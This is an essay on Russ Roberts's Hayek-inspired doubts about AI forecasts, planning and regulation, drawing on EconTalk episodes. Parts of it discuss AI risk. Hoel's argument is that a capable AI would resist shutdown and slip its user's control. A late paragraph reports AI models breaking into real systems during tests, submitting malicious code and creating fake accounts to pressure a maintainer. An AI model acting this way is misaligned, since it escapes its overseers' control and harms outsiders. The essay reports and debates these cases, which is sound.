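# Russ Roberts's Hayekian humility applied to AI forecasts and AI regulation

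## What Russ Roberts takes from Hayek

Russ Roberts is an American economist and the host of EconTalk, a weekly podcast of hour-long interviews. He has spent much of his career explaining to non-economists the ideas of Adam Smith, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, and Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992), the Austrian-born economist who shared the Nobel prize in 1974. Roberts's conviction that nobody can know enough to predict or direct a complex society comes mainly from Hayek. He brought it to his conversations about artificial intelligence, which center on what anyone can forecast, plan or regulate.

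EconTalk began in March 2006 with an interview about parenting. It had passed a thousand episodes by early 2026, according to the Hoover Institution, the Stanford research centre where Roberts is a fellow. Roberts is also president of Shalem College, a liberal arts college in Jerusalem. His web page, *About Russ Roberts*, lists two rap videos that set Hayek against John Maynard Keynes, an animated poem about bread, three economic novels and the book *How Adam Smith Can Change Your Life*.

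In May 2019, Roberts was a guest on the economist Tyler Cowen's podcast, in the episode *Russ Roberts on Life as an Economics Educator*. When Cowen asked which of Hayek's books had influenced him most, Roberts chose *The Fatal Conceit*, a short, dense book that he used to give away, though he said nobody read past the first few pages. He also called himself a big fan of Hayek's Nobel lecture. But he found Hayek's argument that successful societies win out over their neighbours "a bit overconfident".

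### The price of tin

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) asked what problem a society has to solve when it tries to build a rational economic order. He granted that if one mind knew all the resources, techniques and preferences involved, the problem would be purely one of logic. Economists had already worked out that, in the best arrangement, the rate of exchange between any two goods must be the same in all their uses. If one factory would give up two tons of copper for a ton of tin, and another would give up a ton of tin for one ton of copper, a swap would help both.

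In a real society, the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among many people, and nobody can gather it in one place. This is the knowledge problem. Much of what Hayek had in mind was ordinary knowledge, such as where a machine stands idle, who has surplus stock, or which tramp steamers are sailing half-empty, which a shipper can make a living from knowing. A central office would have to work from statistics, which lump together items that differ in place and quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. So Hayek wanted to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot". But that person also knows too little, since events on the far side of the world affect what he should do.

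Hayek uses the example of tin to show how prices let people respond to changes they know nothing about. If a source of supply fails, or somebody finds a new use for the metal, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. A manufacturer who has never heard of the lost supply or the new use sees only the higher price, and uses less tin or switches to a substitute. The substitute then becomes scarcer, so its users economise too, and the adjustment spreads to other substitutes. Tens of thousands of people move, as Hayek put it, "in the right direction", though hardly any of them know the cause and none of them need to.

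Hayek's argument goes further than the complaint that officials have poor incentives. The economist David Henderson, writing for Econlib in February 2025 about an EconTalk episode on the socialist calculation debate, pointed out that Hayek's central planners would lack the information they need even if incentives were not a problem. But Hayek thought the market's adjustments were "probably never 'perfect'", and a price reflects only what buyers and sellers have reason to act on. A reader commenting on Henderson's post asked on what grounds Hayek would have opposed a tax on carbon dioxide emissions. The tin example gives no grounds for opposing one, because the price of coal reflects how scarce coal is but not the harm its smoke does to other people.

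Even if everybody answered a planner's questions honestly, the planner would still lack their tacit knowledge, which is what people know how to do, or would choose, but cannot fully state in advance. Hayek came close to this idea when he remarked how much people have to learn in a job after finishing their theoretical training. Roberts gives an everyday example in his 2017 essay *Understanding Emergent Order in Our Daily Lives*. Late on a Saturday night, someone decides to host a brunch. The next morning they go to the bakery planning to buy a particular mix of a dozen bagels, and at the counter they add a pumpernickel. A survey on Friday could not have recorded that order because the customer had not yet decided on it. The bakery handles such orders by making a little extra of everything.

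### Order without a designer

Roberts most wants his audience to notice emergent order, a pattern that results from many people's actions without anyone having designed it. Brunch works out, for example, although nobody is in charge of bagels. In *The Reality of Markets*, which he wrote just after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, he starts with two ordinary experiences. If the house is cold because someone turned the thermostat down, you turn it back up. If it is raining, you can't change the weather, so you fetch an umbrella. Language fits neither case. No one decided that "to google" would be a verb. It became one because enough speakers found it useful.

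Roberts thinks it is a mistake to treat such a pattern as if someone could set it with a thermostat. After the hurricane knocked out oil refineries, politicians threatened sellers who raised the price of gasoline. Drivers feared shortages, lines formed in some cities, and stations ran out and closed early. Roberts uses this example to draw a wider distinction between engineering problems, such as putting a man on the moon, which can be solved with enough reason and resources, and problems such as poverty, where the outcome emerges from how millions of people respond.

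Roberts does not admire every emergent order. In the 2017 essay, he marvels that cities have fresh bread without a "bakery czar", and explains that a second bakery on a street stays if it makes a profit and closes if it loses money. But he adds that rush-hour traffic is emergent too, and so is racism, which he calls evil. He also wants government to provide roads and enforce contracts. In his account, bread differs from traffic in its feedback. When people move into a city, profit draws in more bakeries, but nothing comparable relieves the roads. Deciding whether to leave an emergent order alone therefore requires finding its feedback and seeing what it rewards.

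Adam Smith described this kind of planner before Hayek did. In a passage added to the 1790 edition of *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (first published in 1759), he wrote about the "man of system", who is so in love with his own ideal plan of government that he thinks he can arrange people like pieces on a chessboard. Smith objected that in human society "every single piece has a principle of motion of its own". Hayek's complaint is that the planner does not know enough, but by Smith's argument even a planner who knows a great deal might fail, because the people he moves have aims of their own. Smith also wrote that where the lawmaker's aims and the people's own motions coincide, the game "will go on easily and harmoniously", which leaves room for laws that go along with what people already want.

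Roberts also often quotes the American economist Thomas Sowell: "There are no solutions. There are only trade-offs." A trade-off is a choice in which more of one good means less of another. The magazine *Skeptic* gives an example from photography, where closing the aperture brings everything into focus but lets in less light. Sowell used the idea to make a political argument. In a passage of *Basic Economics* that Angry Bear's review of the book (2025) reproduces, he complained about people who want to save Mono Lake, in California, and don't want anyone to weigh that against other uses of the same resources.

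### Patterns and particulars

Hayek turned from planning to prediction in his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (Hayek, 1974). Inflation was accelerating that December under policies that most economists had recommended, and he told his audience that the profession had "made a mess of things". He blamed economists' imitation of physics. Physicists have done best where a few variables account for what happens. Where there are many variables, statistics can sometimes be used instead of information about each one. An insurer, for example, needs to know only how often houses burn, not which ones will.

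Hayek saw societies as structures of "organized complexity", a term he borrowed from the scientist Warren Weaver. In such structures, the result depends on how the individual elements connect, and not only on their properties and how often each kind occurs. Predicting a particular event would require full information about every element. Without it, one can make only "pattern predictions", which Hayek had described in his 1964 essay "The Theory of Complex Phenomena". A pattern prediction covers some general attributes of the order that will form, without specifics about its parts.

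Hayek's example was a ball game between players of about equal skill. If we knew the state of each player's attention, perceptions, heart, lungs and muscles at every moment, we could probably predict the result. Nobody can find those things out, so the result can't be predicted scientifically. Spectators who know the rules of various games can still tell very soon which one they are watching and what kinds of action to expect. Roberts makes a similar point with a favourite baseball story. He told Cowen he was thrilled to get Bill James, the pioneer of baseball statistics, to say that we know about a thousandth of what we could know about the game, and added that baseball is "a very narrow, controlled environment".

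Hayek thought the difficulty in making predictions was getting the facts. Given the facts, he said, a modern computer could easily put them into the formulae and derive a prediction. He cited sixteenth-century Spanish schoolmen, who held that the mathematical price of a thing depended on so many circumstances that only God could know it. In *Lesser degrees of explanation*, the philosopher Scott Scheall calls this a data problem and argues that Hayek's method implies a separate "theory problem", which concerns the models and would need its own remedy.

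Pattern predictions have content because they can turn out false. Hayek's theory of unemployment could not predict the wage at which every welder would find work, but it did imply that a general rise in wages, with the money supply constant, would cause unemployment. He accepted that the theory would fail if no unemployment followed. Such predictions can also be bold. In the same lecture, Hayek warned that the inflationary policies of the day were likely to make large-scale unemployment inevitable later on. Anyone who takes from him only the advice to distrust forecasts has to explain why he made this one. Hayek gave no rule for how general a prediction must be to count as a pattern prediction, and the choice of threshold can matter a good deal.

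Hayek wanted policymakers to act like gardeners, who provide the right conditions for growth, rather than craftsmen, who shape each piece. This fits his preference for general rules over official discretion. He wanted students of society to take "a lesson of humility" from all this, and at the Nobel banquet he half-seriously proposed that laureates swear "an oath of humility", promising never to go beyond their competence in public.

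### Three claims

In the 2019 conversation Roberts moved freely among these ideas, sometimes within a single answer. They contain at least three claims, and support for one is not automatically support for another:

- Planners lack the knowledge they need.
- Detailed forecasts of complex societies are unreliable.
- Some choices have no correct answer to compute.

Rush-hour traffic shows that planners can lack the knowledge they need even when forecasts are good. Roberts calls it as predictable as the sunrise, and anyone with last month's records could estimate how long it will take to cross a certain bridge at 8:30 on Tuesday morning. But an official who wanted to reserve the road for the most important trips would need to know why each driver is on it, which the records don't show.

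The reverse is possible in Hayek's own thought experiment, in which a single mind has all the data for a small, self-contained economy. If the steward of an island knew all its supplies, skills and wants, she could assign work sensibly each morning and correct the plan the next day. She still could not predict what the island would look like in ten years, after storms, quarrels and inventions that nobody has yet thought of.

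Some choices have no correct answer even when all the facts are known. The tin problem does have one. Hayek allowed that it was "just conceptually possible" for one fully informed mind to reach the solution that the market reaches, so the only obstacle in that case is ignorance. But he was assuming "a given system of preferences". If California knew exactly what saving Mono Lake would cost and what would follow, its residents could still disagree about whether to do it, even with nothing left to calculate. Sowell's saying alone doesn't establish this, because a trade-off lacks a correct answer only when nothing fixes how much of one good is worth how much of the other. A photographer trades focus against light, for example, but one setting may well be best for a given picture.

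Roberts seems to hold all three claims, but on rather different grounds. On planners, he told Cowen he doubts "we're that good at altering culture in knowable ways". On models, he described losing faith. As a young economist out of Chicago, he thought his models described the world and the good statistical studies were the ones on his side. By 2019 he thought none of them were very good. He was admitting a past mistake more than making an argument, and his view is more sweeping than that of Hayek, who kept a place for theories that evidence could refute.

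Roberts objected most heatedly to the idea that well-being can be calculated. Economists began by explaining what people buy, he said, and somehow became judges of how well people live, as if there were "a function that translates stuff into well-being". He called that "grotesque". His example was the idea that universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, could replace the pride and dignity of a job well done. Roberts knew that an economist could treat dignity as one more good to put into the function, but he rejects the underlying belief that everything important can eventually be measured. His book *Wild Problems* applies the same idea to decisions such as whether to marry or have children.

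Roberts told Cowen that government and regulation should in general be smaller, and he could not think of an area where he wanted more regulation than the average American does. Cowen then suggested higher capital requirements for banks, and Roberts agreed. He reasoned that if the government cannot credibly promise to let banks fail, they keep their profits and leave their losses to taxpayers. He thought more regulation would be better than that arrangement, though not as good as the laissez-faire he would prefer.

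## The extinction forecasts of 2023

Roberts discussed extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI kills all or nearly all people, with the philosopher Nick Bostrom on EconTalk as early as 2014. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* is about AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task. Roberts later summarized Bostrom as arguing that such an AI would understand people well enough to trick them into serving its goals. Roberts remained sceptical. He wrote a long follow-up to the episode and used to say that if an AI got out of control, someone could just unplug it.

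Roberts returned to the question in the spring of 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. Between 3 April and 15 May he published conversations with the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Tyler Cowen. Hoel feared that AI could destroy humanity, Yudkowsky was sure that it would, and Cowen thought people like them had not made their case. On 27 June Roberts recorded a fourth conversation, with the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, and gave his own view in it.

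### Why Hoel alarmed him

At the start of EconTalk's *Erik Hoel on the Threat to Humanity from AI* (2023), Roberts congratulated Hoel on being the first person to alarm him about AI. An essay by Hoel about the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had given Roberts "a bad feeling in the pit of my stomach". In a long exchange with a New York Times reporter, the chatbot had called itself Sydney, declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife.

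In the conversation, which EconTalk (2023) recorded on 6 March, Hoel was worried about Sydney's successors. He did not think Sydney itself was dangerous, and called it too erratic to carry out a plan. He began with how general the new systems were. A chess program threatens nobody because it only plays chess. Language models could answer questions on almost any subject, and Hoel judged them already more general than most people, though much less reliable than an expert. He said that by 2025 or 2030 there could be systems more general than a human and at least as intelligent as anyone alive.

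He then explained how companies make these systems by asking Roberts to imagine alien neuroscientists who want a child to be good at mathematics. They set a test, and the child gets half the answers right. The aliens consult a perfect scan of the child's brain, work out which connections would have produced better answers, and rewire the brain to match, without explaining anything to the child. The child now gets full marks on that test and 80 per cent on a new one. The aliens have taught the child something general without knowing what it is. Engineers train a neural network in much the same way, by adjusting its connections until it predicts text well, so they can't tell from the method what else the network has learned to do.

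Hoel also argued that a sufficiently capable system would have reasons to resist control, whatever task it was given. Suppose someone tells it to carry a box across a room. It can't deliver the box if it loses power or if its user gives it a different job, so it has reasons to keep itself running and to get away from the user. AI researchers call this instrumental convergence, because very different goals lead to the same intermediate ones. Hoel traced the idea to Marvin Minsky, an early AI researcher at MIT.

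Hoel used two comparisons to suggest what might follow. The first was with the something like nine human species that existed about 300,000 years ago. He thought ours probably exterminated the others. The second was with how people treat wildlife today. Hoel had recently found an injured rabbit outside his door and called an animal rescue service, then went home and ate a pizza with pork on it. People may be fond of the animals next door, he said, but they will build a parking lot over them, and the animals will "never know why". Economist Writing Every Day's follow-up to the episode, *EconTalk Extra on Erik Hoel* (2025), used wild deer as the example. People don't necessarily bear deer any malice, but they pay little regard to the welfare of each one.

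Among other objections, Roberts said the chatbot was only slightly smarter than the replies Gmail suggests at the bottom of a message. Hoel answered that training a network to predict text doesn't limit what it can learn. To complete a story well, for example, it needs some grasp of human motives. Evolution similarly shaped people to spread their genes, but that doesn't mean people are harmless.

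Roberts also doubted that such a system would have desires. He suggested that the Sydney transcript might have felt creepy only because he was reading its words as if a person had said them. Hoel agreed that people would make this mistake all the time, and he doubted that language models were conscious. But he thought the danger came from intelligence, and he saw no difference between acting intelligently and being intelligent. He said a world of unconscious machines pursuing their own goals might even be worse, because nobody would be left to experience anything.

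Roberts also doubted that anyone could stop the research, because people always want things better, faster and cheaper. He didn't expect the political system to respond thoughtfully to an existential threat. He may well have been right about both, but neither is a reason to think extinction unlikely, and if Hoel's argument is sound, they make the outlook worse.

Hoel's essay imagines the other human species sitting around a campfire and inviting *Homo sapiens* to join them because the newcomer has better tools. Roberts said this story made the hair on the back of his neck stand up and made him more willing to think the analytical arguments might carry some weight. Later in the conversation, he suggested that humanity might be at a "watershed moment". But he said that in his "saner moments" he could still step back and see the technology as primitive autocomplete.

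Hoel kept his forecast vague on purpose because he thought that scenarios like Bostrom's, in which an AI running a paperclip factory turns everyone into paperclips, only invite people to quibble over the details. He claimed that AI would become a problem at some point, perhaps in five years, perhaps in fifty. This is closer to what Hayek called a pattern prediction than to a forecast of particular events, so Hayek's doubts about detailed forecasts apply less to it. But Hayek also wanted pattern predictions to be testable, and Hoel's claim could not be proved wrong for decades. By 2030, people could check only what he predicted about how capable AI systems would be, which doesn't determine what the systems will do.

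### Yudkowsky's certainty and Cowen's demand

Yudkowsky left much less room for doubt. According to the description of EconTalk's *Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Dangers of AI* (2023), he insists that once AI becomes smarter than people, everyone on earth will die. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has published on his blog the transcript of a podcast roundtable that he, Yudkowsky and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took part in, and it includes a compact version of the argument:

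1. At the present rate, people will build something that is smarter than humanity and that they do not understand.
2. They will not have been able to shape its preferences.
3. Anyone who is near something much smarter than they are, which does not care about them one way or the other, probably ends up dead.

In the same discussion, Marcus said that he didn't find extinction particularly likely, but he worried that machines would cause mayhem because nobody knows how to make sure they do what people want. So someone can accept that AI's preferences are hard to shape and still reject the forecast of extinction. The argument that an indifferent AI would kill everyone also requires that the AI want something people depend on and that people be unable to stop the AI from taking it.

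Hayek's example of a ball game whose result nobody can predict scientifically assumes players of about equal skill, so it does not rule out this sort of forecast. A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can confidently predict the result without being able to predict any of the grandmaster's moves. If superintelligence would be as far above humanity as the grandmaster is above the beginner, ignorance of the details is not a reason to reject Yudkowsky's conclusion. Hayek's caution applies to the assumption that there will be such a contest, with one AI or a group of AIs on one side and humanity on the other. Whether there will be one depends on who builds the systems, how many there are, what people use them for and how everyone else reacts. Those are facts about a complex society, of the kind that Hayek thought nobody could gather.

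Cowen appeared on EconTalk a week after Yudkowsky. According to the description of the episode, *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he argued that people worried about AI needed to make a more convincing case and were too willing to empower the state over a risk that was far from certain. Cowen reprinted this description in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), so he presumably thought it fair.

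On the show, Cowen said he had asked many well-informed people whether there was any mathematical model of how AI was supposed to end the world. As far as he could find out, about twenty years of serious discussion of AI risk had not produced one. With COVID and climate change, he pointed out, anyone can judge the models and see how they do against data. He didn't want to dismiss the idea, but he wanted the people who held it to show their models and assumptions so that others could discuss them.

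A model would have had some use even without data, because the worriers would have had to write down each step and show which ones their conclusion depended on. But it couldn't have shown that the steps were true. Anyone can write a simulation in which control collapses because AI gets better at deceiving people faster than people get better at supervising it, but that result follows from the growth rates the modeller chose. Hayek might also have been wary of requiring a mathematical model before a claim could be discussed scientifically, because he complained that economists had gone wrong by imitating physics.

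### Capability and the wish to destroy

By the 7 August 2023 EconTalk episode, *Zvi Mowshowitz on AI and the Dial of Progress*, Roberts had a more definite objection. He said extinction requires both the capability to destroy humanity and the wish to do it. As examples, he said that people are vastly more capable than mice, yet there are still plenty of mice, and that a vacuum cleaner does its job without wanting anything.

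Mowshowitz replied that people will give AI goals. A vacuum cleaner has no desires, but somebody who tells an AI to run a business has given it a goal, and Hoel's argument about the box then applies whether or not the AI feels anything about the box.

The example of the mice is weaker than it looks, because mice survive people's poison and traps by breeding quickly and living on what people leave around. Many other species have died out because people wanted their land, though few people wished them gone. Roberts had come close to saying this himself in March, when he told Hoel that our species finished off its cousins through a combination of murder and "outcompeting them". An AI could likewise wipe out humanity without wishing to, if it pursued a goal incompatible with human survival and cared too little about whether people survived.

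That is a weaker requirement, but an AI would still have to meet it. Hoel's box-carrier runs away from its user because it gives the box priority over anything the user might want next. A system whose goal was to do what the user wanted would have no reason to run, and would put the box down when asked. An argument from the nature of goals can't establish which kind of system training produces, because that depends on the particular machine. Roberts therefore had good reason to ask for evidence on this point.

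### Narratives and data

Roberts told Mowshowitz that there was no data on extinction risk, only competing narratives, and that he found "neither side convincing". He wanted observations that could decide between theories, whereas Cowen wanted to see the theory written out. The campfire helps explain why Roberts might distrust narratives. Three months earlier, one had made his hair stand on end, and he knew that its effect was partly rhetorical.

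Mowshowitz called the demand for a formal model an isolated demand for rigor, meaning a standard applied to one claim but not to others. Cowen has a partial defence, since he named two other dangers that people had modelled. But epidemiologists have past epidemics to work from and climate scientists have long temperature records, while nobody has a record of earlier encounters between humanity and a superintelligence. Mowshowitz's charge is stronger when it comes to the optimists. Someone who predicts that advanced AI will turn out fine is also making a forecast about a complex society, so if the worriers need a model before anyone should believe them, the optimists need one too.

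Roberts said at the time, "I'm more worried than I was a year ago. But I'm not scared." He said Yudkowsky had raised his fear a little, but he was more afraid of what people would do with AI. This fits his two conditions, because when people misuse AI, the machine needs only the capability and a person supplies the wish. It also makes Mowshowitz's reply harder to dismiss, since some of the people who give goals to AI will have bad ones.

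In March Roberts had told Hoel "you actually scared me", so his fear does not seem to have grown steadily over those months. But his view had changed a lot since 2014. He no longer treated unplugging the machine as an answer, and he was giving hours of his programme to people who thought the danger was real.

His doubts about forecasting can't account for the second of his two sentences. If neither side is convincing, the optimists haven't shown that the risk is small, and someone who can't tell how large a danger is has no particular reason to be calm about it. Roberts was entitled to report how he felt, but Hayek's argument supports only "I don't know."

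### If the evidence comes too late

Roberts also conceded to Mowshowitz that decisive data on extinction would come too late to be of use. In the markets Roberts admires as emergent order, people cope with ignorance by making many small mistakes and correcting them. The bakery in his essay does not need to know in advance how many pumpernickel bagels it will sell on Sunday, because it can bake a different number the next week. Extinction would leave nobody to make the correction, so the usual Hayekian reason for letting people try things and see what happens does not apply to it.

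In March, Roberts had cited a principle that favors caution. Hoel guessed that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, justified building systems he had himself called dangerous by multiplying the benefits and harms by their probabilities and finding that the benefits were greater. Roberts said this was a bad way to define rationality. He cited the writer Nassim Taleb, who says that you have to stay in the game and that the goal in such situations is to avoid ruin.

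A repeated bet shows the difference. Suppose a gambler stakes all his money each round on a game that doubles it nine times out of ten and otherwise takes it all. Each round multiplies his money by 1.8 on average, so a person who maximises expected value should keep playing. But his chance of surviving 20 rounds is about 12 per cent (0.9²⁰), and if he never stops he is practically certain to lose everything.

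Taleb's rule still requires a forecast. Almost any large undertaking could lead to disaster by some route that somebody can imagine, so a person who follows the rule has to decide which routes are plausible enough to count. The forecast can be rough. The gambler would be foolish to go on even if he knew only that his chance of losing everything was between 2 and 20 per cent a round. But to apply the rule to AI, Roberts would have to grant that the worriers' narrative is at least plausible, and in June 2023 he had stopped short of calling it convincing.

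Evidence can also arrive in time to be useful without being decisive. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, and the models discounted evidence that they were not. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Roberts had no observations of this kind in 2023. They show AI systems acting against outsiders to complete tasks that people had set them. They do not show a system that wanted to destroy humanity or was capable of it, and nobody can use them to calculate the chance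 that a later system will do so.

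## Whether a machine could know what a planner cannot

About half an hour into his June 2023 conversation with Zvi Mowshowitz, Roberts applied Hayek's argument to AI itself. He argued that an AI, however capable, would lack people's tacit knowledge and some of the data, and would still face trade-offs, which would limit its power to improve or control a society.

Mowshowitz answered that Adam Smith's "man of system", a planner who moves people about like chess pieces, fails because he lacks computing power. He added that many AIs, each acting locally, could form a Hayekian order of their own that could run faster than people can follow.

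These replies support different conclusions. If the planner lacks only computing power, Hayek's limit does not hold for a powerful enough machine. If many AIs would do well by acting locally, Hayek was right, and machines can benefit from decentralization too. The people Smith compared to chess pieces would still have their own aims, however much computing power a planner had. But a planner who could predict how each person would respond might get his way without overruling anyone, by changing what each person finds worth doing.

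### Mises, Lange and the computer

Economists have long debated whether computation could replace markets. Roberts discussed the question with Peter Boettke, an economist at George Mason University, in the EconTalk episode *Who Won the Socialist Calculation Debate (with Peter Boettke)* (2025). They also asked whether AI changes how we should think about planning.

*The Socialist Calculation Debate* (Boettke, Candela and Truitt, 2024) dates the start of the debate to 1920, with the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises. In *AI Won't Save Socialism*, an Institute of Economic Affairs interview, Boettke explains that Mises wanted to know how planners could tell which technically feasible projects were economically viable. For example, engineers may find that a railway could go through a mountain or around it. To choose, they have to compare the explosives and skilled labour for a tunnel with the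 extra steel and land for a detour, so they need a price for each. Mises argued that prices for such goods come from trade between private owners. If the state owns every steel mill, nobody buys or sells one, and the engineers have no price to use.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange agreed that planners needed prices but thought they could set them by trial and error. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) describes his proposal, in which a central board would announce prices and revise them when surpluses or shortages appeared. If shovels piled up in warehouses, the board would lower their price.

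Lange's scheme left out much of what Boettke thinks markets do. In an EconTalk interview excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Boettke on the Socialist Calculation Debate* (2025), he says that property gives people incentives, prices guide them, profits lure them to try new things and losses discipline them. Economists in the 1930s often ignored incentives. Boettke says that H. D. Dickinson began his course on the economics of planning by announcing that he would not discuss them, and that Lange considered them a matter for psychology. A fast computer could revise the price of shovels every second, but it would not give a factory manager a reason to report his costs honestly.

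By 1967, Lange was proposing to put the economy's equations on a computer and get the answer "in less than a second". He called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age". The blog Conversable Economist quotes this from Boettke and Rosolino Candela's 2023 article "On the feasibility of technosocialism", which uses "technosocialism" for the idea that modern computing can make a planned economy work. They give Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese company Alibaba, as an example of someone who believes this. Ma predicted that big data and AI would let people find the market's invisible hand and finally achieve a planned economy unlike the Soviet Union's.

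Boettke and Candela reply that Lange and Ma mistake a knowledge problem for a computing problem. Anyone who assumes perfect knowledge and an unchanging world has assumed the difficulty away. In a real economy, firms learn their costs by producing things, and customers learn what they want by choosing. The Daily Economy's *The Knowledge Socialists (Still) Can't Calculate* similarly argues that prices reflect people's judgements under uncertainty and are not simply the result of correct arithmetic.

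Supporters of planning have accepted some of this. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020), a paper in favour of automated planning, says that even opponents no longer consider computation an obstacle. But it calls the knowledge objection "still very valid", because a planner with unlimited computing power would not know what to compute. Ma's proposal has a related weakness, since much of Alibaba's data records what people bought at market prices, and those records would stop if a plan replaced the market.

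Murphy warns in *Can AI Solve the Socialist Calculation Problem* that even Austrian economists sometimes conflate Mises's calculation problem with Hayek's knowledge problem. Suppose a machine learned everything that every foreman and shopper knew, including how much of one thing each would give up for another. It would be the all-knowing mind of Hayek's thought experiment, and could work out the relative value of steel and timber for itself. Mises's objection matters most for a machine that knows less, such as one that knows every production technique but has to guess what people want.

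### Knowledge that does not exist yet

Some of the knowledge a planner needs does not exist until somebody tries something. A reader commenting on Econlib's post about the Boettke episode gave the example of craft beer. He wrote that even a perfect calculating machine could not have worked out that people would suddenly take to very hoppy beers. The change happened because home brewers made what they liked while farmers looked for new markets for their hops.

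Roberts had discussed another example in the 2024 EconTalk episode *When Prediction Is Not Enough (with Teppo Felin)*. Felin, who studies strategy and innovation, argued that if the Wright brothers had let AI guide their decisions, they would almost certainly never have flown, because all the evidence indicated that human flight was impossible. He contrasted prediction from data with experiments that people run because they believe something the data do not support.

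The example overstates the evidence against heavier-than-air flight, since birds had always shown it was possible. It also leaves out the many inventors who were just as convinced but wrong. An economy gains from such people when many of them can try, at their own expense, and others can copy the few who succeed. The experimenter doesn't have to be human. An AI could brew fifty small batches of beer, sell them and keep the recipe that people bought again. But it would then be taking part in the process of discovery, and a central office that relied on thousands of such AIs, each free to act on its own guess, would have rebuilt much of a market.

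A test of computer planning therefore has to include discovery. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* compares central planning with a system that has several decision-making centres, but notes that its experiment does not yet give both systems the same discovery problem. If the quantities of flour and labour needed for a loaf are fixed and known at the start, a central planner already has much of the knowledge Hayek thought it would lack.

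In the EconTalk episode *In Defense of Intuition (with Gerd Gigerenzer)* (2025), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer discussed the limitations of AI "in its current form" as a replacement for human intuition. Because it is limited to current AI, his claim is more modest than the one Roberts put to Mowshowitz, which applied even to a very capable AI.

### Learning what workers cannot say

The best recent case against Hayek's conclusion concerns tacit knowledge that people already have. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that powerful AI shifts control towards the centre because it can codify local knowledge that used to be tacit and process far more information than people can.

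A technician may be able to tell from the sound of a pump that it will soon fail. If he can't explain how, his employer has to station him near the pumps and let him decide when to replace one. But if the company records the sounds and his decisions for long enough, a model may learn to make the same call. The company would then own knowledge that used to be inseparable from the technician, and headquarters could apply it in every plant. His knowledge would have become "alienable", the term Goldfarb's *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* uses to describe the model.

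Hayek wrote that the knowledge he had in mind "by its nature cannot enter into statistics". The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) took this to imply that even an all-powerful language model could not deal with dispersed information. That inference is doubtful, because a model that learns from recordings of a particular pump does not have to work from the totals that Hayek's central office received.

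Roberts's undecided bagel customer is a harder case, but here too a model might do well enough. It would only need to predict roughly how many pumpernickels customers will buy in total. A few years of Sunday sales would be a good guide to that, though not to demand for a kind of bread that nobody had sold before. So AI probably weakens the argument from tacit knowledge most in settled trades, and least where people are still finding out what they want.

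AI could also help planners react faster. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) includes reaction time in its account of Hayek's argument, because conditions keep changing and a centre that collected all the information might still act on it too late. A system that reads every sensor and sends out instructions within seconds would remove much of that delay.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less autonomy for local managers, and they find the early evidence largely consistent with this. They also describe conditions that can still favour decentralisation. But unlike a planner who runs a whole economy, a large firm buys its steel and hires its staff at prices that outsiders help to set, and it can lose customers to a competitor if it plans badly. The success of such firms would not show that anyone could do without those prices. A worry remains, because,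 as a reader commenting on the Cosmos Institute's blog wrote, the arguments against a totally planned economy do not exclude a society "dramatically more centralized than it is today".

The centre could also damage the knowledge it relies on. In a mathematical model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, a person who makes an effort to learn about their own situation also adds a little to what the whole community knows. AI advice replaces some of that effort. For example, if mechanics accept a system's diagnosis every time, fewer of them will puzzle over an odd fault and tell others what they found. This result comes from a model and depends on how much advice replaces effort, but it is a Hayekian reason to worry about an AI that gives good advice.

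### "You don't optimize governance"

Roberts's point about trade-offs does not depend on any of this. He returned to it on 24 February 2026, when Tyler Cowen came back to EconTalk (2026). Cowen said a big part of him believed AIs would write new laws better than people could, though he didn't think people would let them. Roberts doubted AI would be good at such things. "You don't optimize governance," he said, because governance is almost inherently about trade-offs.

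Cowen replied that he would vote for Claude or GPT over most current leaders. He did not fully agree with the models, but he thought they gave better answers about governance, on average, than the people in office. He expected governments to use them as aids, and thought the real problem was whether anyone would listen.

Roberts's objection does not settle Cowen's comparison, because if a budget involves trade-offs with no correct answer, the finance minister doesn't have one either. An adviser can still help by identifying options that are worse than another in every respect, such as a bus timetable that costs more and carries fewer people. Preferring the minister for the remaining choices requires some other reason, such as voters' ability to remove her.

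Cowen said in 2026 that his biggest worry was that governance would get worse, with or without AI. He expected officials to face a flood of well-written but pointless AI comments on proposed regulations. He also said that political models are worse than economic ones, so by his own account nobody could model his biggest worry well, although in 2023 he had asked people who feared extinction to show him a model.

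On 12 March 2026, Roberts made a stronger claim to Dean Ball, the main staff drafter of the White House's AI Action Plan. Ball was on EconTalk to discuss the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over the military use of Claude (EconTalk, 2026). He asked Roberts to imagine that a system smarter than everyone at the Department of War decided what counted as mass surveillance of Americans.

Roberts found the word "smarter" misleading. He imagined the Secretary of War asking Claude how to force Anthropic to do what he wanted. Claude might well suggest threats that the Secretary had not thought of, but Roberts believed it could never advise him on whether making them was right. "There's no answer to that question," he said, and calculating faster or reading more philosophers would not supply one. A machine could offer a utilitarian calculation, which adds up the benefits and harms to everyone, but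 Roberts is not a utilitarian.

Roberts asked an AI about strategic decisions at his college and asked it to justify its advice. He called the result an illusion. He worried less that AI would make the wrong decision than that people would assume whatever it said was right.

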